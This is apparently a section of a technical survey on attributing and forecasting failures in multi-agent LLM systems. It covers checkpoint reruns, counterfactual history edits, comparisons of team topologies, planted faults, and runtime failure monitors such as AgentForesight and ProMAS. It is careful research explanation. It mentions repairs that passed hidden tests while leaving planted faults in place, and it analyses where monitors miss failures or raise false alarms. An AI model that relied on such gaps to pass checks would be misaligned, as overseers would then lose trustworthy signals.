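DoVer, an automatic debugger from December 2025, treats each attribution as a hypothesis to test. It first divides a failed trace into trials, each with a plan and the steps that carry it out. For each trial, a language model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason. Another prompt turns this diagnosis into a small edit to the orchestrator's plan or to its instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores a saved checkpoint from just before the suspected step, makes the edit, and lets the system continue. It does this three times for each suspected cause because the agents' behaviour varies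 between runs.

A suspected cause counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns complete the task. If fewer succeed but at least two follow the edit, the cause counts as partly confirmed when the reruns make more than about 20% extra progress toward the answer, and as refuted when they make less. The remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not or could not carry out the edit.

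| Tasks | Causes tested | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus, mathematics | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The first three sets used Magentic-One, and the last used a mathematics team built with AG2. Across the first three, DoVer confirmed 49 of 234 suspected causes (21%) and refuted 46 (20%), but more than half of the tests were inconclusive.

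One refuted hypothesis concerned a question about a Florida train timetable. The model attributed the failure to the web agent not opening a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, the agent opened it again and the reruns still failed. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues later added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, after which DoVer could solve this case and two other inconclusive ones.

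The confirmed cases are weaker evidence than they look, because the DoVer paper does not report reruns from the same checkpoints without an edit. An agent team can fail once and succeed the next time by luck. If unedited reruns succeeded 20% of the time, at least two of three would succeed in about 10% of tests, so DoVer would confirm a wrong diagnosis that often even if the edit did nothing. At 30%, it would do so in about 22% of tests, more than the share confirmed on either set from Who&When. Two other methods, which criticised the finished run and then revised the answer or let the team continue for another round, repaired none of the 26 failed GAIA cases from Who&When. That suggests going back to an earlier step helps, but it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the edit or just from rerunning from that step.

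The model that wrote the edits was also given the correct answer. Its prompt included an instruction not to reveal the answer, but the edits could still have steered the agents towards it.

A failed repair doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong either, because the rerun may fix the original error and then hit a new one. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, counts such reruns separately.

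### A successful repair from a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a judge reads the software team's trace and concludes that the coder ignored the rule about existing orders. A debugger tells the coder to skip any order already in the database. All three reruns succeed, and the debugger marks the diagnosis as confirmed. But the coder never received the rule, because the planner had left it out of the specification. The repair worked because it gave the coder the missing rule one step later. If the planner leaves out a different rule, the team will fail again.

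*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) measured how often agents repair a fault without correctly diagnosing it. In its experiments, single agents received simulated organisms, each with a fault in its gene network, and had to both restore the organism to health and identify the fault. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% and Sonnet 35%. A likely reason is that changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it, much as the extra instruction to the coder compensates for the planner's omission.

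Repairs can also leave faults in place. In *RoboDx* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 repaired robot software that contained one or two planted faults. On the tasks with two faults, 49 of its repairs passed every hidden test, but only 17 of these removed both faults. The agent may have noticed some of the remaining faults and left them alone, because its prompt asked for minimal fixes. The hidden tests could not distinguish these from faults it missed.

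Even a repair aimed at the right place may work for another reason. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a help assistant for supercomputer users that asked too many follow-up questions, so its developers changed its prompt. Answers also changed on the control questions, which the edit was not meant to affect, so the developers could not tell whether the new instruction had worked or whether any change to the prompt would have had a similar effect. They concluded that they needed a placebo, meaning a changed prompt without the instruction being tested.

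### Changing one thing in the history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a stricter standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the system to a point in the middle of the run, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They should then compare the result with what the same agent does from the same point without the change. An analyst may instead use a less demanding method, such as an LLM judge, if its answers have been checked against tests of this kind.

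One paper argues that a finished trace shows what happened together with the failure, but not what the failure depended on. Its example is a safety benchmark in which attacks reach an agent through different routes. Responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route, so the high share doesn't show that agents trust such responses too much.

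Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change a history. The examples apply them to the software team.

| Change | What it involves | In the software team |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Correct an error in the record | Put the missing rule back into the specification |
| Provenance swap | Keep the words but attribute them to someone else | Present the specification as the user's own |
| Placebo history | Substitute harmless text of the same length | Add a sentence about file names instead of the rule |
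| Counterfactual injection | Add an error where there was none | Delete the rule in a run that had it |

Editing the history does not undo what the agents have already done. If the team has already run its program on the live database, correcting the specification leaves the duplicate orders in place, and the agents then work from a history that doesn't match the database. To measure the full effect of the omission, the developer has to restart from a point before the import.

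Some methods test an explanation without observing a complete rerun. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a suspected step to see whether the outcome changes, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it predicts the rest of the run when that cannot be executed. Chen and colleagues' rerun method for TraceElephant executes the change but checks only the next three steps, so it can show that the suspected agent behaves better but not that the run would have succeeded.

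*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) includes the control that DoVer lacks. Shah keeps every action before a chosen step, has the model choose again at that step with no edit, and runs the remaining steps many times. This measures how often choosing again is enough to change the outcome.

An unedited rerun can also mislead, because everything after the chosen step is new too. Redrawing a harmless early step may appear to fix the run when a better choice later actually fixed it. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a redraw still makes a measurable difference. In the software team, this is the tester's approval if testing again sometimes catches the omission, and otherwise an earlier step.

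Sometimes a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose the team fails only if the planner drops the rule and the tester also misses it, and each makes its mistake in 30% of reruns. Rerunning the planner's step and everything after it lowers the chance of failure from 100% to 9%, and rerunning only the tester's step lowers it to 30%. The two effects, 91 and 70 points, add up to 161 points, which is more than the 91 points to be explained.

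Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over every combination of keeping or redrawing the other steps. Here they give each agent 45.5 points. On a synthetic model with this structure, Shah's program estimated 44 and 45 points. Shah has validated the method only on small synthetic models.

Other controls can rule out alternative explanations. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a diagnosis by adding a repair message to a recorded run, then uses the result to revise the diagnosis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the experiments also included a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. If these controls worked as well as the real repair, the diagnosis would have little support.

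*Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from a point partway through a run with the chance of failure from the start. Of 25 natural failures by small tool-using agents, 13 had a point after which failure became clearly more likely. In five, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, so there was no wrong step to find. The other seven gave unstable results.

### Whether the restored run is the same run

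All these reruns assume that the system has returned to its earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure this and report a replay certificate, which states how often a restored run with no edit matches a reference run that was never restored. They found no such figure for DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay or the other methods they examined.

Their own test shows how a restore can go wrong unnoticed. They used a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script, rather than a language model, chose every action. They took snapshots at 24 points and restored each one five times. A hash, a short code calculated from the saved data, confirmed that the copies were identical. They also started each copy with the same random seed as the live run, so that it would draw the same sequence of random numbers.

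The five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the live run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

The mismatch arose because the snapshot did not save the live run's position in the random number sequence. The live run had already used some of the numbers, while each copy started again from the beginning. The copies therefore all drew the same numbers, but not the ones the live run drew next. When the researchers saved and restored the position too, all 24 copies matched the live run at both failure rates. Repeating the recorded steps from the start with the same seed worked equally well.

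Comparing copies with each other would have missed this problem, so they need to be compared with a live run or one rebuilt from the start. The test used no language model, so it can't show whether such differences would change what an agent does. The differences never changed the final grade, because the script kept retrying until the tools worked. The results therefore don't show that DoVer's verdicts are wrong, but nobody has measured how faithful its restored runs are.

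An exact match between restored and live runs may be impossible when another company hosts the model. In four comparisons, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model the same request twice with the same seed, and the answers differed every time. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls gave identical answers. For hosted models, they recommend repeating both the restored and live runs many times and checking that their average results differ by no more than a margin chosen in advance.

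### Rerunning the software team

The experts in the earlier example all flagged the planner's specification, but the repair appeared to confirm that the coder was at fault. The developer can now restore the team to each of two points, with the database as it was before the import, and run each version 20 times. The figures are invented.

| Restart from | Change | Runs that duplicate orders |
|---|---|---|
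| Just before the coder starts | None | 18 of 20 |
| Just before the coder starts | Placebo sentence in the specification | 17 of 20 |
| Just before the coder starts | Missing rule in the specification | 2 of 20 |
| Just before the planner starts | None | 12 of 20 |

A second attempt or an irrelevant edit rarely helps the coder, but the coder nearly always follows the rule once the specification contains it. This counts against the claim that the coder ignores rules and supports the experts' view that the missing rule caused the failure. The original repair worked because it gave the coder that rule.

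In the last row, the team starts again from the user's request and still fails in 12 of 20 runs, so the omission was probably not a single slip. The developer should check whether the planner dropped the rule in those 12 runs too. If it did, a better prompt for the planner or a handoff check would be a more lasting fix than an extra instruction to the coder.

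## Experiments that vary the architecture

Rerunning a failed run can show what went wrong, but a developer choosing between designs needs to know how they compare over many tasks. Records from existing frameworks don't provide a fair comparison, because the frameworks differ in more than their topology. Kim and colleagues therefore built five designs and ran them on the same tasks with the same prompts, tools and models.

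### Five designs on six benchmarks

The latest version of the study, from April 2026, covers 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one design on one benchmark. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were current in 2025 and range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5.

The baseline is a single agent with up to ten turns. Each team has three working agents. In the independent design, a final step concatenates their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized design, an orchestrator directs the workers for up to five rounds and reviews their work before combining it. In the decentralized design, the workers debate for three rounds to reach a consensus. The hybrid design is the centralized one with some direct communication between workers. The table gives each team's result relative to the single agent's score.

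| Benchmark | Task | Single agent solves | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office work | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
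| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The centralized team cut the failure rate on Finance-Agent from 65% to 37%, while the independent team raised it on PlanCraft from 43% to 83%. Topology alone would not have predicted these results well, since the centralized team did best on one benchmark and worst on another. Independent teams came last on five of the six benchmarks, but they might do better if their agents voted on an answer. The differences on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are uncertain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks there, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

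Kim and colleagues report that all designs had the same reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per run, but their other figures are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a centralized team took 27.7. The two solved about the same share of tasks, yet the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. The reported budget may not count messages between agents. If the teams did get more computation, that could explain part of their gain in finance, and it would make their losses in PlanCraft look worse.

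### Why teams helped with finance and hurt with crafting

The traces suggest a reason for the contrast. In one PlanCraft task, a single agent crafts a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six pieces of diorite into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. In the centralized team, one agent researches the recipe, although the lookup is instant. Another checks the inventory, which everyone can already see, and a third does the crafting. Only the third agent's work is necessary, and the messages to coordinate the other two use up budget.

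A team can divide more of the work on a financial question about a merger. The single agent searches the news, then company filings, and continues one step at a time without searching widely enough. The centralized team can search different kinds of sources at once, and the orchestrator combines the findings.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams do badly when each step depends on the one before. Both examples fit this conclusion, but they are only two traces, chosen to illustrate a contrast between benchmarks, and those benchmarks also differ in many other ways. A direct test would use one kind of task and vary only how much its steps depend on each other.

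Their complexity score does not predict well whether teams help. It rates each benchmark from 0 to 1, and they propose that teams help below about 0.40 and hurt above it. Finance-Agent scores 0.407, just above the threshold, but has by far the largest gain. BrowseComp-Plus scores 0.839 and has a small gain with the best team, while SWE-bench scores 0.255 and has none. The score also depends partly on how much performance dropped when teams attempted the benchmark, so an analyst could not calculate it without running teams first.

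With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, while the decentralized team using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. Kim and colleagues warn that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four, but the Flash result shows that this limit does not always hold.

The same study also tested 13 mixed-model teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model, while decentralized ones scored 2 points higher. These results are weak evidence against mixing models to avoid shared blind spots, because most of the mixes replaced some strong agents with weaker ones. Only one team combined strong models from different companies. It had a Gemini 2.5 Pro orchestrator and GPT-5 workers, and it scored 17%, the lowest of the 13.

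### What the regression explains

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its 19 predictors include the model's score on a general capability index, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as the number of messages per turn. Some predictors are interactions, which are products of two quantities. With an interaction between overhead and tool count, for example, the equation can account for extra turns doing more harm on tasks with many tools.

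They report the quality of the fit as R², which compares the equation's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

If three configurations succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time and the equation predicts 30%, 50% and 70%, R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or 0.89. An equation that predicts no better than the average success rate does has an R² of 0. Kim and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats a held-out test five times, holding out a different fifth of the configurations each time.

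The full equation reaches a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so its typical error is about 21% smaller than that of a constant guess (√(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79). Nearly all of that R² comes from model capability, tool count and agent count, which reach 0.360 on their own. Adding the coordination measures raises it to 0.363, and adding everything else raises it to 0.373.

The first version of the study made the full equation look much more useful. It covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, without SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. A model using the same three facts scored only 0.283, while the full equation scored 0.513, an apparent benefit of 0.230. With six benchmarks, that benefit fell to 0.013, and several coefficients shrank or changed sign.

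| Interaction | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent's success × agent count | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Efficiency × tool count | −0.330 | −0.096 |
| Overhead × tool count | −0.141 | −0.033, not significant |
| Error amplification × tool count | −0.097 | +0.022, not significant |

The last row is the most relevant to failures. In the first version, Kim and colleagues concluded that errors spread more severely when agents have many tools. With two more benchmarks, the results no longer supported this conclusion.

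The 260 configurations provide only six independent readings of the effect of tool count, because tool count has a single value for each of the six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the significance tests, treating configurations from the same benchmark as a cluster. The p-value for tool count rose from below 0.001 to 0.172, and the one for efficiency × tool count rose from 0.002 to 0.205. Statisticians usually warn that such tests produce p-values that are too small when there are few clusters, although Kim and colleagues describe them as conservative in that case.

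Even the result they call their most robust, that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks (capability saturation), has weaker support than it seems. The p-values they cite for it, 0.004 with clustering and 0.018 after correction for testing many predictors, are for the coefficient on the single agent's success rate alone. That coefficient is positive, which means little more than that tasks easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team. The term that tests saturation is the interaction between that success rate and the number of agents, and its p-values are 0.105 and 0.084.

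### What "17 times" means

The study's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot be the ratio of independent teams' failure rate to that of single agents, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks and 17.2 times that is over 900%. Both figures are also far above 3, the limit for three agents in Banu's model of how errors spread.

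In the latest version, Kim and colleagues distinguish two measures. Task-level amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in a trace, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17.2 is a trace-level figure, and the table lists it beside the average failure rates, which appear to cover the original four benchmarks.

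| Design | Trace-level amplification | Tasks failed | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The last column is calculated from the one before it, and its values are slightly below the range of 1.1 to 1.3 that Kim and colleagues give. Either way, the differences in actual failures are small. Decentralized teams had higher trace-level amplification than centralized ones but failed slightly less often. It is unclear how the trace-level measure applies to independent agents, which never communicate and for which Kim and colleagues report no coordination failures.

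In the regression, the main effect of trace-level amplification on success is 0.014 (p = 0.658), so there is no sign that designs with higher amplification do worse overall. But the regression could hardly have detected harm from spreading errors, because every centralized team gets the same amplification value, 4.4, whether it uses GPT-5 for finance or Gemini 2.0 Flash for crafting. The other coordination measures are also constant for each design. Kim and colleagues took them from finished traces, and the main ones did not change when they added two benchmarks.

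A measure with one fixed value per design carries no more information than the design's name. Someone forecasting the behaviour of a new centralized team would use the value 4.4 because the team is centralized, without knowing how that team handles errors. In the first version, the full equation beat one that used only labels for the five designs (0.513 against 0.430). That gain must come from letting the effect of a design vary with the task, which could also have been done with labels.

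The constants also make the individual coefficients almost meaningless. Five designs provide only four independent differences, but the equation has seven terms that depend only on the design, so more runs of the same designs could not separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of overhead, redundancy and the other terms. One of the seven, efficiency, is also calculated from the design's average success rate, and success is what the equation is meant to predict.

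Error amplification interacts significantly with the single agent's success rate (−0.080, p = 0.022). Designs with high amplification do relatively worse on tasks that one agent handles well, as the independent team did on PlanCraft. The interaction remains significant when Kim and colleagues allow for clustering (p = 0.030), but not when they correct for testing 19 predictors (p of about 0.31). Since the independent team's amplification of 17.2 is so much larger than the other values, the interaction may mostly reflect that design's poor results.

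Kim and colleagues count errors by type, which is more useful for learning how a design fails. They draw on the MAST taxonomy but use four categories of their own.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Accumulating numerical errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
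| Omitting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Failing to coordinate | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

The designs in these experiments share prompts, tools and models, so the differences between them are better evidence about topology than the differences between ChatDev and MetaGPT. They suggest that an orchestrator that reviews the work catches many omissions, and that letting workers communicate directly creates new chances for misunderstanding. But centralized teams failed on about as many tasks as single agents, even though they made fewer errors of three kinds. Many of the errors probably did not determine the outcome, as in Huang and colleagues' collection of traces.

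### Choosing a design and forecasting its failures

Kim and colleagues report that their equation picks the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based on model capability alone. In Google's January 2026 announcement, they described this as 87% of "unseen tasks". According to the latest version of the paper, however, the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that were also in the training data. For example, a test might hold out GPT-5 on PlanCraft when the training data already showed that other models did best on PlanCraft as single agents. A more demanding comparison would be with a rule that always chooses the design that did best on the same benchmark in the training data, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

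Results are much less encouraging for whole benchmarks left out of training. The first version reported an R² of 0.89 on this test, which was surprisingly high because unfamiliar benchmarks should be harder to predict. The latest version gives no figure and acknowledges that the equation has difficulty predicting success rates on new kinds of task. The 87% figure is unchanged, although the equation behind it has changed considerably.

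An appendix tests the equation on three newer models that were not in the data used to fit it, using BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that was. All three models have the same capability score, so the equation makes the same five predictions for each.

| Design | Predicted success | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
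| Decentralized | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Centralized | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The equation ranked the hybrid first every time, but the hybrid never performed best. The equation also ranked the single agent second, although that design came last with both Gemini models. Its predictions were off by 7.7 percentage points on average. Predicting any single number between 35% and 49% for all fifteen results would have given a smaller average error. With about 100 tasks per result, chance could explain some of the differences between designs, but probably not the hybrid's 17-point shortfall with GPT-5.2.

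The 45% threshold did better. Kim and colleagues proposed it when they had four benchmarks, then checked it on two they added later, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, so this was a real forecast. They predicted that some team would beat the single agent when that agent scored below 45%, and that no team would when it scored 45% or more. This held in 15 of 16 cases.

Nine of the 16 cases were below the threshold, and all nine fit the rule. This is weak evidence, because the best of four teams has four chances to beat the single agent by luck. If all five designs were equally good, the single agent would score highest only about one time in five. The seven cases at or above the threshold are better evidence, since no team improved on the single agent in six of them. Chance also makes the rule look better here, because a single agent that happens to score well on 20 tasks is both more likely to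 pass 45% and harder to beat. Still, a developer could reasonably run a single agent first and use the rule to decide whether a team is worth trying.

Developers can learn little about failures from the threshold or from a correct choice of design. The decentralized team was the best choice for BrowseComp-Plus on average, but it still failed on 65% of tasks. A developer who picks it doesn't know which tasks it will fail, whether the cause will be an omission or a bad search, or at which step the run will go wrong. The choice also depends only on how many tasks each design solves, so a design that occasionally deletes a database could rank first.

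### Planting faults in different topologies

Researchers can also compare topologies by deliberately introducing faults and seeing how well each design still performs. An early experiment of this kind, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers either rewrote an agent's role description so that the agent would make subtle errors or inserted errors directly into its messages.

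Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear chains, and the order was the same for both models and both methods. The researchers attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several agents' answers to the same subtask and can reject one that differs from the rest. Some of the agents with a rewritten role lost track of that role and made the corrections other agents requested, so they may have been easier to correct than an agent that makes a genuine mistake.

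Those models are long out of date, so the sizes of the drops should not be applied to current systems. Zhou and colleagues' October 2026 experiment uses newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, on 100 tasks in website use, software repair and office work. It isn't a replication, because it damaged, delayed or removed messages and left the agents themselves unaltered. The ranking looks reversed, with flat workflows handling the disruptions far better than hierarchical ones.

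The two experiments use the names "hierarchical" and "flat" for different designs. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical workflow, a supervisor delegates to one worker and receives one report, so it has nothing to compare the report with. Their flat workflow is a chain from planner to worker to verifier to a final decision, with an extra link that takes the worker's evidence straight to the decision. In both experiments, the more robust design gives the deciding agent a second source, and a forecast based on these names would not account for that.

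Whether the second source helps depends on where the fault occurs. The table shows how often runs with DeepSeek succeeded at website administration tasks after a message was lost.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an action | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| The result of an action | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| The worker's evidence, on its way to be checked | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% |

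Runs that lost the result of an action often still succeeded because the worker could look again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 such runs in the sequential and hierarchical workflows. The worker received a later copy of the table it needed in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later copy failed. The worker had finished looking by the time it handed over its evidence, so if that handover was lost, only the extra link could save the run.

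This also explains the flat workflow's wide overall lead, with 53% success against 3% for the other two. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment struck the handover of evidence, where the flat workflow has its extra link. When faults struck earlier, the workflows differed by less than one percentage point. The scoring also widened the gap, since a run could fail for lack of delivered evidence even if its answer was correct. A different mix of faults would have given a different average, so a developer needs to know which faults are likely before using these figures to compare designs.

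With this mix, topology mattered more than the choice of model. On 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%. The extra link removed mostly failures that were easy to notice, so just over half of those remaining in the flat workflow were silent, meaning that the run continued without rejecting the damaged message or stopping. In the other two workflows, about 18% of failures were silent.

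A second path also has to be independent of the fault. Zhou and colleagues added a check that fetches the evidence again if any of it is missing or inconsistent. In the sequential workflow, this rescued all 18 runs when only the first handover was corrupted, but none when the corruption also reached the refetched copy. The flat workflow succeeded in both cases, but failed all 18 runs when the corruption reached its extra link too.

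A worker's mistake is like that last case, because every copy of the worker's report contains it. In the software team, sending the planner's specification directly to the tester would help if the coder received a damaged copy, but the tester still wouldn't learn the rule about existing orders, because the planner never wrote it down.

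## Warnings while a run is under way

Even with the best design, a developer cannot tell in advance which runs will fail, but they can also have a monitor read each run as it unfolds. After every step, the monitor must either let the run continue or raise an alarm, based only on the trace so far.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 240 of the software team's 1,000 runs, and 160 of those alarms are in the 200 runs that would fail if left alone. Its recall, the share of failures it catches, is 80%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 67%. The other 80 alarms interrupt runs that would have succeeded. There are 800 such runs, so the false-alarm rate is 10%.

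Lead time is how early an alarm comes, and it depends on which event one counts back from. Suppose the planner drops the rule about existing orders at step 4, the import program runs on the live database and damages it at step 25, and the run ends at step 30. An alarm at step 10 comes 20 steps before the end and 15 before the damage, but 6 steps after the error. It detects the error early enough to prevent the damage. To predict the error, the monitor would have to raise its alarm before step 4.

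Common scores such as AUROC do not capture this difference. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, regardless of when in the run the score occurred. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) examined single models that sometimes start repeating themselves and continue until they reach the length limit. A rule that only checks whether a response has hit the limit gets an almost perfect AUROC, but it can never give early warning. They also trained linear probes on the models' internal activations. In two of the three models, the first alarm came a median of 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, while in the third it usually came afterwards. Some failures can therefore be foreseen, though a repetition loop is a much simpler failure than a lost requirement.

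### How false alarms add up

A small false-alarm rate per step can become a large one over a whole run. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, it will stop 26% of sound 30-step runs (1 − 0.99³⁰). For the software team, that means 208 of the 800 successful runs, so fewer than half of the alarms would be correct even if the monitor caught all 200 failures. To stop only 5% of sound runs, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per step.

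A sound run that looks odd at one step will probably look odd at the next, so false alarms cluster in fewer runs than they would if steps were independent. A 1% false-alarm rate per step could therefore stop anywhere from 1% to 30% of sound runs. A developer can avoid this guesswork by recording the highest risk score in each of several hundred successful runs and setting the threshold so that only, say, 10% of those runs would have exceeded it.

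Precision also falls when failures are rare. If a monitor flags 80% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, 67% of its alarms are correct when one run in five fails, but only 14% are when one in fifty fails. Most test sets contain far more failures than a company would tolerate in a live system, so precision measured on them is too optimistic for live use.

### An auditor trained on paired prefixes

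Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to audit multi-agent runs. At each step, the model outputs either "safe" or the number of the faulty step, the responsible agent and a reason. Their dataset, AFTraj-2K, has 1,158 successful traces and 1,114 failed ones. Most come from small teams, such as a solver with a verifier, a coder with a tester, or a manager with a search agent.

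Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees two versions of each failed trace, one ending just before the decisive step and one including it. The correct answer is "continue" for the shorter version and an alarm for the longer one. Because the versions differ only in that step, the model has to learn what makes it an error. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. A correct "safe" earns 1 point, while a false alarm or a missed error loses 1. A correct alarm earns more the closer the step it names is to the labelled one, with additional credit for naming the right agent.

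The test set had 169 sound runs and 163 failed ones. The table compares the trained auditor with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best untrained model. The precision and the alarm counts for failed runs are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm (recall) | 125 of 163 (77%) | 142 of 163 (87%) |
| Failed runs with the right step | 97 of 163 (60%) | 88 of 163 (54%) |
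| Sound runs with an alarm | 4 of 169 (2%) | 73 of 169 (43%) |
| Precision | 97% | 66% |

The trained auditor's main advantage is that it rarely interrupts a sound run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro catches more failures, but a team that acted on every alarm it raised would interrupt over two-fifths of its sound runs. Zhang and colleagues report an overall score, Exact-F1, of 66.4 for their auditor and 46.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their written definition of the score's precision component leaves out alarms on sound runs, but the published scores for these two models only make sense if those alarms are counted.

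The false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 2% in ordinary use. The sound runs had to pass a filter that removed any trace with a tool error or a step that strayed from its goal, whereas more than half of the successful runs in the MASIF collection contained a minor error. Three of the auditor's four false alarms are consistent with this. In one, a verifier's tool rejected the correct answer, 11, and the auditor raised its alarm before the verifier had reworked the problem and confirmed the answer.

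The researchers also planted more than half of the failures. The auditor's Exact-F1 is 27 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on mathematics and 30 points higher on coding, where most errors are planted. It is only 7 points higher on research questions, where most failures are natural. Differences between the tasks could also contribute to this gap, but Xu and Gao found that other trained detectors also did much better on this collection's planted errors than on its natural ones.

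AgentForesight learns to detect errors after an agent makes them, not to predict them. The correct answer one step before the decisive error is always "continue", so a perfect auditor would raise no alarm until an agent had made the mistake.

### Jumps in estimated risk

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProMAS*, try to estimate the risk of a message before an agent writes it. A language model turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, and the difference between two consecutive lists represents what the latest message changed. ProMAS sorts these changes into 30 types and estimates how risky it is for one type to follow another:

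risk = (count in failures + ε) / (count in failures + count in successes + β),

where ε and β are small constants that prevent extreme values for rare pairs. A small neural network then predicts which types are likely to come next, and ProMAS averages their risks, weighted by probability. It raises an alarm when this average passes a baseline and has jumped by more than 0.15 since the previous step, or when it is very high regardless of any jump.

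The test used the multi-agent traces of Who&When, a fifth of them for training and the rest for testing. ProMAS identified the decisive step in 34 of the 148 test traces (22.97%), after reading 26.79% of the log on average. MASC, a monitor that judges each message after an agent has written it, did so in 32 (21.62%), after reading 42.19%. The difference of two traces could easily be chance. Without the rule about jumps, ProMAS identified the decisive step in 22 of the 101 Captain-Agent traces instead of 25.

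A monitor can read little of the log without being good at predicting failures. One that always raised an alarm at the first step would read almost nothing, and Naagarajan and Streif's figures imply that it would be right on 16% of the Captain-Agent traces. Zhao and colleagues count alarms before the decisive step as mistakes and define a rate for them, but they do not report that rate. When ProMAS answers correctly, it has estimated the risk from earlier messages alone. But 77% of its answers were wrong, and it is unclear in how many of those cases the alarm came too early, too late or not at all.

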